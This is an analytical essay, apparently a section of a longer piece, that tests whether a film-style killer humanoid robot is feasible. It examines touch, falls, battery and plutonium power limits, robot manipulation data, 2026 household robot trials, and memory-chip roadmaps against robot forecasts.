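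Brooks illustrates the value of touch with videos from the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops matches, fumbles, and takes four times as long. A reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that nobody lacking touch could find the right object in a bag without looking.

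A poor sense of touch would probably limit the film machine less than a factory robot. Door handles, steering wheels and triggers are large, rigid and designed to tolerate imprecise handling, so the machine could probably use most of them without fine touch. Repairing its own arm would require a better sense of touch.

### Balance and falls

According to the ETH Zurich researchers, a humanoid's balance sensors are at least as good as the human inner ear. The races show that humanoids can stay upright at speed, though they still fall sometimes. Inami and colleagues' G1 veered across its lane and fell about five seconds into its 400-metre semifinal. Its lane detection had looked wrong before the start, but the team had no time to fix it.

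Brooks argues that falls make full-size walking robots too dangerous to be near. Most humanoids have powerful motors and stiff legs, unlike the springy legs of humans. They recover from a stumble by quickly putting a lot of energy into their legs. If the robot falls anyway, its legs swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is in the way. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, and Brooks says it needs eight times the energy to move in the same way. Its fall releases 16 times the energy, because the heavier body also drops twice as far. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it is walking.

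A commenter on the essay who appears to work for Agility Robotics wrote that the company's Digit robot now uses its motors to imitate springs, and that factories already accept robots that work in an area closed to people. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could work safely outside such an area. Brooks told readers not to expect it soon.

His argument gives good reason to expect full-size walkers to arrive slowly in homes and hospitals, where someone has to certify that they are safe. It gives little reason to consider a Terminator distant, because a machine meant to kill people would not need a safety certificate, and a robot that injures bystanders when it trips is already dangerous.

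The film machine's own problem with falls would be surviving them. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a rigid metal body absorbs impacts badly and cannot heal, and that one broken part can put the whole robot out of action. Two remedies look promising:

- *SafeFall* (2025) describes a program that watches for a fall the robot can no longer prevent. It then takes control of the body, spreads the impact over a longer time and a larger area, and protects the fragile parts. It worked on a real G1, including when a rope tripped the robot at 3 metres a second.
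- *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested padding on a humanoid called PM01. Without it, one or two hard falls cracked the casing, damaged circuit boards and jammed joints. With it, the robot fell more than 30 times in a row and got up each time with no visible damage.

### The Shenzhen fights

EngineAI's T800, a robot 173 centimetres tall, takes its name from the *Terminator* films, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'* (2025). On July 16, 2026, EngineAI opened a fighting tournament in Shenzhen for 32 teams, all using T800s.

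In the opening bout, a robot called White Eagle kicked another, Matador, in the head. The organisers told Global Times' *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on* (2026) that Matador lost its head and the sensors in it but kept punching, and finished the match using the systems in its torso. Hiru News, citing Newsweek, reports instead that Matador fought on only briefly with its head hanging from its neck, and that the head came off completely when the robot collapsed. The second account is more believable because the organisers were also selling the robot.

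Even in that version, the robot stayed on its feet for a while after serious damage because its balance systems were not in its head. The film machine is more vulnerable because its chip is in its skull. But a kick has far less energy than a fuel tanker explosion, and the published accounts do not establish whether people were steering the robots. The fights are therefore evidence of little more than tough joints and good balance.

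### The battery

Chiam and colleagues estimated a humanoid's battery at 2,000 watt-hours, which would weigh about 10 kilograms. How long it lasts depends on what the robot does. In the table below, the figures for light and heavy work are round numbers. The other two assume a 70-kilogram robot that walks as efficiently as Cassie or runs as efficiently as MIT Cheetah, a four-legged robot with a cost of transport of 0.52.

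| Activity | Power | Time on one charge |
|---|---|---|
| Light work | 400 W | 5 hours |
| Walking at 1.4 metres a second | 670 W | 3 hours |
| Heavy work | 1,500 W | 80 minutes |
| Running at 7 metres a second | 2,500 W | 48 minutes |

In 48 minutes, the runner would cover about 20 kilometres, just short of a half-marathon, which would explain why the robots in Beijing changed batteries. Annemarije de Boer reports in *China's Robot Combat League Is Testing AI That Could Redefine Industry* that the T800's stated battery life is four hours. That figure would fit light work better than fighting.

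People don't use much less power than this. The ETH Zurich researchers estimate that a person uses 300 to 450 watts when walking and 700 to 1,500 when running. But people can carry far more energy, because ten kilograms of body fat hold about 90 kilowatt-hours, 45 times as much as a battery of the same weight.

The ETH Zurich researchers also estimate that petrol delivers about 20 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, even after the engine wastes 70% of it. Ten kilograms of petrol could therefore run a robot at 400 watts for about four days, ignoring the weight of the engine. The researchers excluded engines because of their noise, heat and fumes, which are a problem in a home but might not matter to someone building a weapon.

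A robot in a city could also plug itself into a wall socket. An American household socket supplies about 1.5 kilowatts, enough to refill the battery in about an hour and a half. But the robot would have to stop several times a day to recharge, which would make a machine like the one in the film easier to escape.

### A power cell for 120 years

The film's 120 years are another matter. Even at an average of only 300 watts:

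300 watts × 8,766 hours a year × 120 years = about 315 megawatt-hours

That is the energy in about 158,000 humanoid batteries, which would weigh almost 1,600 tonnes.

Only nuclear sources hold that much energy in a small space. Plutonium-238, which powers several of NASA's space probes, gives off about 0.57 watts of heat per gram, and its output halves every 88 years. Over 120 years, one gram releases about 385 kilowatt-hours, so a little over 800 grams, which would fit in a coffee cup, would release as much energy as the robot uses.

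Turning the heat into electricity is the hard part. The generator on NASA's Curiosity rover weighs about 45 kilograms and contains 4.8 kilograms of plutonium dioxide. When new, it turned about 2,000 watts of heat into 110 watts of electricity, or 2.4 watts per kilogram of generator. At that rate, a robot that needs 300 watts would have to carry about 120 kilograms of generator. A small battery could cover short bursts of running, but the plutonium would still have to supply the robot's average power.

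The plutonium also gives off less heat as it ages, falling to 39% of the original after 120 years, so a generator that must still supply 300 watts at the end has to start at about 775 watts. That raises its weight to roughly 320 kilograms. When new, it would give off about 14 kilowatts of heat, as much as seven room heaters, and the robot could not turn the heat off. NASA designed a generator about four times as efficient, which would have given off much less heat, but it produced less than twice as many watts per kilogram, and NASA cancelled it in 2013.

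Radiation is a smaller problem with plutonium-238 than with most nuclear fuels because it mainly emits alpha particles, which a thin metal casing stops. A fission reactor can produce more power, and its output doesn't decline the way plutonium-238's does, but it emits neutrons and gamma rays, which pass through thin metal and damage electronics as well as people. The shield alone would be too heavy for a legged robot to carry. NASA expected its 10-kilowatt Kilopower reactor, designed for bases on the Moon and Mars, to weigh about 1,500 kilograms, as much as a car.

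The film's power cell does not break any law of physics, but nobody knows how to build it. It would have to produce many times more electricity per kilogram than NASA's generators, with very little waste heat.

### Wear and repair

Even with unlimited energy, the moving parts would wear out. If a robot walked eight hours a day at one stride a second, each knee would bend about 10 million times a year and 1.3 billion times in 120 years. Human joints wear out too, but bone and muscle repair small injuries overnight and grow stronger with use. Gears can't repair themselves, and they loosen with use. As Kim and colleagues ran in the gears of their arm, the friction fell but the backlash, or play between the teeth, grew. Some running-in is useful, but a joint with too much play can't place a hand or foot accurately.

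The 2026 competitions lasted from seconds to a few hours, so they provide little evidence about wear. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that the true measure of progress will be humanoids working by themselves for hours in warehouses and factories. Owners of factory robots manage wear by replacing parts on a schedule, and a humanoid maintained this way in a workshop could presumably last for many years. The film machine has no workshop, so it would have to find or make spare parts and fit them itself. Fitting them is delicate work with small screws and connectors, so the machine's endurance would depend on its hands as much as on its power cell.

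## Learning to handle the physical world

The other half of premise 5 is about skill. A robot with ample chips and a good body must still learn how to act, and most of the skill it lacks is in handling objects. Robots learn this far more slowly than they learn to run, mainly because training data for it is scarce. Even so, in 2026 they began doing chores in homes they had never entered. One company's robot folded laundry almost perfectly, and another's completed a wider set of chores a little over half the time.

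### Why running is easier than searching a bag

Humanoids can outrun the fastest people, but they fall far short of a person's ability to find one shirt by feel in a full gym bag, an example from Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*. One reason for this gap is that robots can practise running in a simulator. Figure trained the balance layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Even if each ran at real-world speed, an hour of training would provide about 23 years of practice.

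Simulated practice is much less useful for handling objects. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) explains that handling depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how materials bend and how microscopic roughness affects friction. Engineers can't measure these accurately enough to simulate them well, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Walking and driving tolerate larger errors. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

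Success is also easier to measure in running than in searching a bag. A simulator can score every step by how far the robot has moved and whether it is still upright, but a search gives little feedback until the robot pulls something out. The contents also differ from bag to bag and shift whenever the hand moves, whereas a running track hardly changes. The film machine's chases are therefore closer than its searches of people's homes to what robots already learn well.

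### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Brooks argued that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. They rely on end-to-end learning, in which a model learns to turn inputs into outputs without hand-written steps in between. His argument runs as follows:

1. End-to-end learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models, but engineers had chosen the inputs well. Speech programs usually receive sound already split into short frames and frequency bands, a technique that comes from telephone engineering. Image programs receive pixels in a grid and use a network design inspired by animal vision. Language models receive text split into tokens.
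2. Touch has no such tradition. Nobody has developed a way to record it, store it, send it elsewhere and play it back.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Companies train humanoids mainly on video and teleoperation, which record little or no touch.
5. More of this data will therefore not produce dexterity.

Besides the match-lighting videos, Brooks supports step 3 with work from David Ginty's laboratory at Harvard, which has identified fifteen families of nerve cells involved in touch. Muscles and tendons also sense stretching and tension, which tells people how much force they are using. According to Johansson's research, people judge an object's material by eye, choose their grip accordingly, and quickly correct it if they guessed wrong. Brooks suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, while most robot models learn which action fits the current sensor readings.

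His examples for step 4 are Tesla and Figure. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing ordinary tasks. Figure planned to gather first-person video through *Project Go-Big*, with help from Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes.

The best objection, to step 3, came from Oliver, a commenter who researches robot hands. He noted that the woman with numb fingertips had never handled anything without touch, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find another way to light the match. His group's soft robot hands can manipulate objects for long periods without sensors because the material adapts to the object's shape. Oliver still agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion.

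Another reader pointed out that sceptics once expected language models to fail because they had no experience of the things words refer to. Brooks admits that their success surprised him too. But language models had the internet to learn from, and robots have no equivalent source of data.

### The data gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated how far robot training data lags behind the text and images that companies use to train large vision-language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all of that text and imagery. The figure is plausible, since 15 trillion tokens of text, for example, is about 11 trillion words, which would take about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of contained about one year of robot activity and had taken almost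 a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

This calculation assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, and that collection never speeds up. Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long. He thinks learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he argues that companies need a faster way to collect the data.

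Goldberg considers four sources of robot training data. Teleoperation records exactly what a robot's motors did, but every hour of data takes an hour of a skilled operator's time. Simulation is inaccurate for handling objects. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably work out precise finger movements from it. Goldberg prefers the fourth source, robots already doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. People still have to help a few times an hour when a machine drops a package.

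Since then, companies have greatly expanded a cheaper method, recording people instead of robots. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), people did chores with handheld grippers that recorded the movements a robot's gripper would have to make. For *GEN-1* (April 2026), Generalist used wearable devices. The table compares these collections with Ambi's and with those for π0, GR00T N1.7 and LingBot-VLA. Ambi's total in hours comes from MIT LIDS, and the figures for π0 and GR00T N1.7 come from Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA.

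| Model or company | Source of the data | Hours | Years of nonstop recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Teleoperated robots | About 10,000 | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA | Nine types of robot | About 20,000 | 2.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | First-person video of people | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | People using handheld grippers | Over 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Package-sorting robots at work | 200,000 | 23 |
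| GEN-1 | People wearing recording devices | Over 500,000 | 57 |

If recordings of people count as much as recordings of robots, GEN-1's data narrows Goldberg's gap from 100,000-fold to about 1,750-fold. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film their chores. At a total cost of $20 an hour, that would buy about 5,700 years of video and narrow the gap to less than 20-fold.

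Data from people seems to help robots. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person human data before teaching them tasks on a real robot. The robot did better with each increase in data, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

Total hours are a misleading measure of training data, though, because variety often matters more than repetition, according to research that *Teach and Grow* (2026) reviews. Ambi's 23 years of package-sorting data would probably help a household robot less than a much smaller collection from many different homes.

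### Holson's household contests

The 15 household contests that Benjie Holson published in September 2025 turned out to be a good test of Brooks's argument. Brooks, who works with Holson, cited two of them as things any eight-year-old can do: hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* required each robot to work autonomously in a single uncut video at normal speed, but allowed it ten times as long as Holson took. He chose tasks he thought would need a better sense of force and touch, finer finger control or more precision than robots had.

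Robots completed most of the tasks within about three months. The table shows who had completed each task by the time Holson published a second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang the dress shirt: nobody |
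| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

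A video of a robot doing a task requires only one successful attempt. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that its robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks on average, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data because the model had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks. A version without that earlier training completed none of the tasks.

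Most of the exceptions in the table involve the robot's hands. The company's gripper is too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the company didn't attempt the dress shirt. Its robot peeled an orange with a tool, which broke the rules. Holson wanted the robot to receive the key in its hand and turn it the right way round without putting it down, but the company's robot picked the key up from a table.

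These results count against Brooks because the robots had no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson says he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. He says a camera on the wrist lets the robot see how its rubber fingers and the object deform, which lets it judge how hard it is pressing. When the robot spreads peanut butter, it can see the knife pressing into the bread. Touch is therefore less essential to these tasks than Brooks's argument implies, though a 52% success rate is still far from human dexterity. A camera also can't see much inside a full bag, and Holson says nobody yet knows how robots will handle that without touch.

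Companies are also starting to record touch. Figure had already given its package-sorting robots force feedback, as *Scaling Helix* describes, and it added fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras to Helix 02. Sunday Robotics collects data with sensor-equipped gloves that match its robot's hands. Brooks told a reader that he was ruling out only training with ordinary cameras. He could be right about that and still be too pessimistic about companies that change what they record.

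World models, including WAMs such as DreamZero, are another way for robots to learn how objects behave. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports that their predictions improve steadily with larger models and more robot data, and that better predictions lead to better plans. World models may still lack precision. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) warns that a robot's training data still limits how precisely it moves, even if it copes well with new situations.

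Holson's second, harder list includes separating an egg yolk, sorting a hand of cards without showing them to an opponent, and putting on a duvet cover in 46 minutes. He has shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

### Trials in unfamiliar places

Holson cautions that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Such failures are common. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models (VLAs) with nearly perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene. Rivière and Denain call adapting to new objects and places the main bottleneck. In February 2026, they assessed six household jobs and found good evidence of this adaptability only for laundry folding and tidying.

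Researchers have tried to make tests less dependent on one laboratory's setup. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven universities and institutes compared seven robot models in pairs, without fixed tasks or locations. After more than 600 trials, this method ranked the models more accurately than conventional testing, but a ranking doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in someone's home.

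A trial that Figure published in September 2026 gives a better idea. Its humanoids, running a new model called Helix 2.5, entered 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, they worked without direct human intervention. 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of the blind evaluation:

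- The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.
- Without earlier training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, the success rate was 9%.

Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. With 420 attempts, luck is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The comparison is strong evidence that data from people can help robots in unfamiliar homes, though a robot that fails 44% of the time would be frustrating to rely on for housework.

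Sunday Robotics reported a much higher success rate for a single chore, folding laundry. In July, its wheeled robot Memo succeeded 99.1% of the time in unfamiliar homes, including with garments it had not specifically trained on, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). Memo learns basic skills from the glove data, then improves by practising on real robots. Sunday says that its other new skills, such as vacuuming and fastening zips, do not yet meet the same standard of reliability.

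Generalist's GEN-1 also averaged a 99% success rate on several tasks after about an hour of robot data for each, compared with 64% for the company's previous model. It autonomously packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and folded 86 T-shirts in a row. These runs show that learned skills can be very reliable when a robot repeats a practised task, but they did not test whether it could cope with a new home.

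Some commercial robots still rely on people for unfamiliar work. Market Business News reports that the robotics company 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000 and lets owners schedule an expert to supervise it remotely when a task is new or complicated.

A Terminator-style robot would have to handle unfamiliar tasks as well as unfamiliar places, and robots are much worse at unfamiliar tasks. In a simulated kitchen, Xiaomi's model succeeded at 80% of simple tasks, 57% of longer tasks it had practised, and 32% of longer tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The best earlier model in that comparison managed 15% on the new combinations. On another simulated test, Xiaomi's model succeeded at less than 4% of tasks with open-ended instructions, the best result of the ten models compared.

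Longer jobs also give a robot more chances to fail. The testable claim near the start requires a robot to enter a house, climb the stairs, find someone, talk with them and do a job, all in the same attempt, nine times out of ten. If these five stages are equally difficult and a failure at any of them ends the attempt, the robot must succeed at each one about 98% of the time. Memo meets that standard for laundry, but the Helix 2.5 robots were far below it for household chores.

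### Whether bigger robot models keep improving

Language models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, and robot models seem to do the same so far. *Teach and Grow* cites an analysis of many robot-learning studies that found similar patterns for data, model size and computing power. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* adds that small models stop benefiting from more data. Its 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving.

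*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* provides the clearest comparison of the effects of data and size. The researchers tested robots on four chores, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag, in places and with objects new to them. The first four rows below vary the data, and the last two vary the size.

| Parameters | Hours of data from handheld grippers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 billion | None | 26% |
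| 5.1 billion | 2,500 | 53% |
| 5.1 billion | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5.1 billion | 20,000 | 75% |
| 2.6 billion | 20,000 | 61% |
| 10.5 billion | 20,000 | 79% |

The last doubling of data cut the failure rate from 31% to 25%. If every further doubling cut failures by the same proportion, a 90% success rate would take about 380,000 hours of data, less than Generalist already has. A 99% success rate would take about 650 million hours, or 75,000 years, which is close to Goldberg's estimate. This projection is very rough because it extends a single step in one experiment, and a slightly different starting point would change the answer by a large factor. It also leaves out practice on a particular task, which is how Memo and GEN-1 reached 99%. Still, it suggests why robots might become fairly good at most chores long before they become reliable at all of them.

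Doubling the model from 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters raised success by only 4 points. The researchers concluded that data, rather than model size, was the main limit on further improvement. At eight bits per parameter, even their largest model would use less than a tenth of Thor's memory. For now, a lack of data limits robots more than a lack of onboard memory does, which weakens premise 3 as an explanation for why today's robots fall short. That could change as datasets grow, because GEN-0's results suggest that a model must be large enough to benefit from more data, and larger models of the same design run more slowly on a robot's computer.

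## Why analysts expect new chip architectures first

Analysts expect changes in chip architecture to arrive before the robot. The evidence for most of those changes is good because companies are already selling the new parts or sending samples to customers. Forecasts about robots are much less consistent. They differ by eight years or more, and none is about a machine as capable as the one in the film.

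### Products, samples and proposals

Chipmakers used to improve their chips mainly by shrinking the transistors, the tiny switches inside them. Stanford University reports that shrinking now brings almost no further savings in cost or energy, so progress has to come from new designs, new materials and better ways of joining chips together. According to the Taiwanese news report *Google技術長來台開講！稱AI將指數級成長 看懂TPU與資料中心設計邏輯* (聯合新聞網, 2026), Google's chief technologist, Amin Vahdat, told a chip exhibition in September that computing is cheap but getting data to the processors is very expensive. Most of the changes below therefore concern memory.

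| Change | What it does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Sends data to a data-centre processor up to 2.7 times as fast as the previous generation | On sale |
| More CPUs for each GPU | Runs the ordinary programs that software agents use | On sale |
| HBM4E | Improves on HBM4 | Samples |
| LPDDR6 | Succeeds the low-power memory now in robots | Samples |
| High-bandwidth flash (HBF) | Keeps very large models close to the processor | Published standard, with devices due in 2027 |
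| Memory-centred computers | Put processors inside a huge memory | Proposal |
| Neuromorphic chips | Imitate the pulses that neurons send | Research |

HBM consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another, with more than a thousand wires running down through them. As Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*, explain, HBM4 doubles the number of data connections to 2,048. Lee (2026), in *Samsung races ahead of SK hynix with HBM4 rollout to Nvidia*, reports that Samsung began mass production in February and that each connection can carry up to 13 billion bits a second:

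2,048 × 13 billion ÷ 8 = about 3,300 gigabytes a second

That gives one stack 12 times the bandwidth of Thor's entire memory. A 14-billion-parameter robot model at 16 bits per parameter would fit in a 36-gigabyte stack, and a processor could read it in under 9 milliseconds, compared with 104 milliseconds on Thor.

HBM uses less energy per bit than LPDDR, so a robot's battery doesn't rule it out. The obstacles are price and supply. Patel and colleagues put HBM's cost per gigabyte at three or more times that of ordinary DRAM, and data centres buy it as fast as factories can make it. The Nation's *Samsung wins ‘world’s first’ battle in HBM4 race* (2026) reports that Micron had sold its whole HBM4 allocation for the year by February. Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (2026) reports that SK hynix began mass shipments of HBM4 to NVIDIA at the end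 of June. Chen's *SK Hynix ships HBM4E samples to customers* (2026) reports that the company was already sending customers samples of the next generation that month.

HBF applies the same stacking to flash storage. The first HBF standard, published in August, covers stacks of 8 or 16 flash chips holding up to 512 gigabytes, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix, Sandisk unveil standards for high-bandwidth flash memory* (2026). TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash* lists a capacity of about 48 to 64 gigabytes for an HBM4 stack, and speeds of 400 to 3,000 gigabytes a second for HBF, depending on the grade.

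The trillion-parameter planner that a robot might need has 500 gigabytes of weights, far too much for Thor's memory, but one HBF stack could hold them. If the planner used only some of its weights for each token, as in the earlier example, reading the necessary 15 gigabytes would take about 5 milliseconds from the fastest grade of HBF and 38 from the slowest, compared with about two seconds from a fast flash drive. Repeated rewriting wears out flash, but a model's weights rarely change. Killian (2026), in *SK Hynix And SanDisk Unleash High-Bandwidth Flash To Fix AI Bottlenecks*, says HBF will work alongside HBM and ordinary DRAM instead of replacing them.

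HBF is not yet on sale. Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, says in MarketBeat's *Sandisk Sees Robust AI Demand as Hyperscaler Deals Support 80% Gross Margins* that the company has finished designing the first chip and hopes to give customers devices to test in 2027. The company had earlier planned to deliver samples of the memory in the second half of 2026, so the work seems to be running late. TechRadar reports that the industry expects commercial use in late 2027 or 2028 and large-scale demand closer to 2030. NVIDIA, the biggest potential customer, has not joined the group developing the standard.

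Joungho Kim, a KAIST professor known as the "father of HBM", expects a more radical change. TrendForce's *“Father of HBM” Predicts Memory-Centric AI Shift as HBF Emerges* (2026) reports his view that memory capacity and bandwidth must both grow by up to 1,000 times, and that engineers will eventually build computers around memory, with the processors embedded in it. Such computers would be hard to manufacture. According to Stanford University, processors and memory need such different processes that factories can't put both on one piece of silicon. SK hynix's more modest H3 design, which is still only a proposal in a research paper, would place HBM and HBF side by side next to a GPU.

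The demand for more CPUs comes from software agents, which spend much of their time running code, searching databases and using other ordinary programs. *How Shifts in Computing from AI Are Changing Chip Architectures* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Dave Patterson, a distinguished engineer at Google, made this point at a conference in September. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* cites a study in which such programs caused up to 90.6% of an agent's total delay. AI data centres now have about one CPU for every four to eight GPUs, and TrendForce expects agents to push that towards one CPU for every one or two GPUs. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gives similar figures in TrendForce's *All Eyes on CPU*, though Intel sells CPUs. This change mostly affects what data centres buy and would do little for a robot with no network link.

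LPDDR6 is the only new memory on the list that could readily replace what robot makers use now, but Patel and colleagues expected little improvement from it. Even if it were 50% faster than Thor's current memory, it would supply only about 410 gigabytes a second, an eighth of what one HBM4 stack can deliver.

Neuromorphic chips would suit a robot well if they worked, because most of their circuits would use almost no power until a pulse arrived. Intel and IBM have built research versions. But in neXt Curve's *Silicon Futures for November 2025*, the chip analyst Karl Freund said that neuromorphic computing would not happen in his "career time", and that he expected more important advances in memory than in arithmetic. If "new chip architectures" means neuromorphic chips, there is little basis for saying they will arrive before useful humanoids.

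### Why new memory is easier to deliver than a new robot

Memory makers already have customers who have promised to pay. *Sandisk's data center pivot drives record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Sandisk has secured tens of billions of dollars in multi-year commitments. Its agreements with three big American cloud companies set minimum prices and generally require a third party to hold money that goes to Sandisk if the customer breaks the deal. These contracts are for flash in general, not HBF, but they give Sandisk a good reason to develop more of it. Tesla started building Optimus on its high-volume production line in October, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that it has published neither a price nor the number of robots built.

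The new memory also builds on existing production. HBM4 is still DRAM, and The Nation reports that SK hynix makes it with an older DRAM process than Samsung's. HBF uses stacked flash chips. Tesla, by contrast, calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever tried to produce in volume, because no supply chain for humanoids existed.

Memory is also easier to test than a robot. A memory stack has a precisely defined job, so a customer can connect it to a processor and measure how fast it returns the right data, without needing a new robot body or recordings of people doing housework. A robot maker has to test how its machine behaves on wet floors and around children, and a failed test may injure someone.

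Chips can still arrive later than planned. According to TrendForce's analysis of CPUs, manufacturing problems delayed one of Intel's server chips by nearly two years, and similar problems could push two of its planned 2026 launches into 2027. A forecast that a chip will arrive in 2028 is therefore only moderately reliable, even if the design is finished.

### Competition for wafers and DRAM

Robots and data centres need some of the same wafers, the thin silicon discs on which factories make chips. Chiam and colleagues point out that Orin, the robot computer before Thor, did not compete with data-centre chips for wafers because it used a Samsung process. Thor uses the same process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and the researchers expect its successors to share processes with later data-centre chips. NVIDIA has good reason to serve data centres first, since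 its gross margin is in the mid-to-high 70s percent on a Blackwell GPU and in the mid-60s on a robot computer.

For now, robots need too few chips for wafer supply to matter much. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million Thor-sized chips in 2030 would take about 10,000 wafers, or one wafer for every 100 robots. They expect a shortage only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030. A shortage of processor wafers is therefore a poor reason to expect the first capable humanoids to be late.

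DRAM is a more immediate problem. Patel and colleagues found that DRAM makers needed ten years to double the data stored per unit of chip area, which once took them 18 months. New factories are the main way to increase supply, and each takes several years to build. HBM worsens the shortage because an HBM chip takes up about twice the area of an ordinary DRAM chip with the same capacity. The wafer area used for the 288 gigabytes of HBM on one B300 GPU could therefore make about 576 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for four and a half Thors.

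Tesla's decision to cut the memory planned for its robot chip shows that this competition for memory already affects designers. Robots' needs are also growing, with NVIDIA's robot computers going from 32 to 64 to 128 gigabytes of memory over three generations, while most of the growth in DRAM production goes to HBM.

The same data centres can also do robots' computing for them. Chiam and colleagues calculate that sharing a GPU uses less DRAM than giving each robot its own computer once about five robots share it, and less processor silicon once about seven do. In their DreamZero test, one B300 could serve at most seven robots, so sharing would save memory but hardly any processor silicon for that model. Better memory would do little to raise that limit, because DreamZero's speed depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. It would help more with VLAs and with large planners that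 generate their reasoning one token at a time.

Cheaper remote computing would help factory and household robots, which could then collect more training data. The film machine would benefit only indirectly, because it has to work without a connection to remote computers.

### What the forecasts are about

Scientific American contrasts two well-known forecasts, from Rodney Brooks and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Elon Musk made his on Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, which ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) and Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describe. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published its own in January. The table compares these forecasts with those about chips.

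| Forecaster and date | What the forecast covers | When | What the forecaster sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goeckeler, 2026 | HBF devices for customers to test | 2027 | Flash memory |
| Kim, reported April 2026 | Google, NVIDIA or AMD adopting HBF | Possibly 2028 | No memory products; he is an academic |
| Freund, late 2025 | Neuromorphic computing | After his career ends | Analysis of the chip industry |
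| Musk, October 2026 | 20,000 Optimus robots a week, and deliveries to other companies | End of 2027 | Optimus |
| Huang, March 2025 | Humanoids, with no task specified | "A few years", and less than five | Computers for robots and data centres |
| Gartner, January 2026 | Fewer than 20 companies using humanoids in production in factories and supply chains | Through 2028 | Research and advice |
| Brooks, September 2025 | The first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years away | Wheeled warehouse robots |

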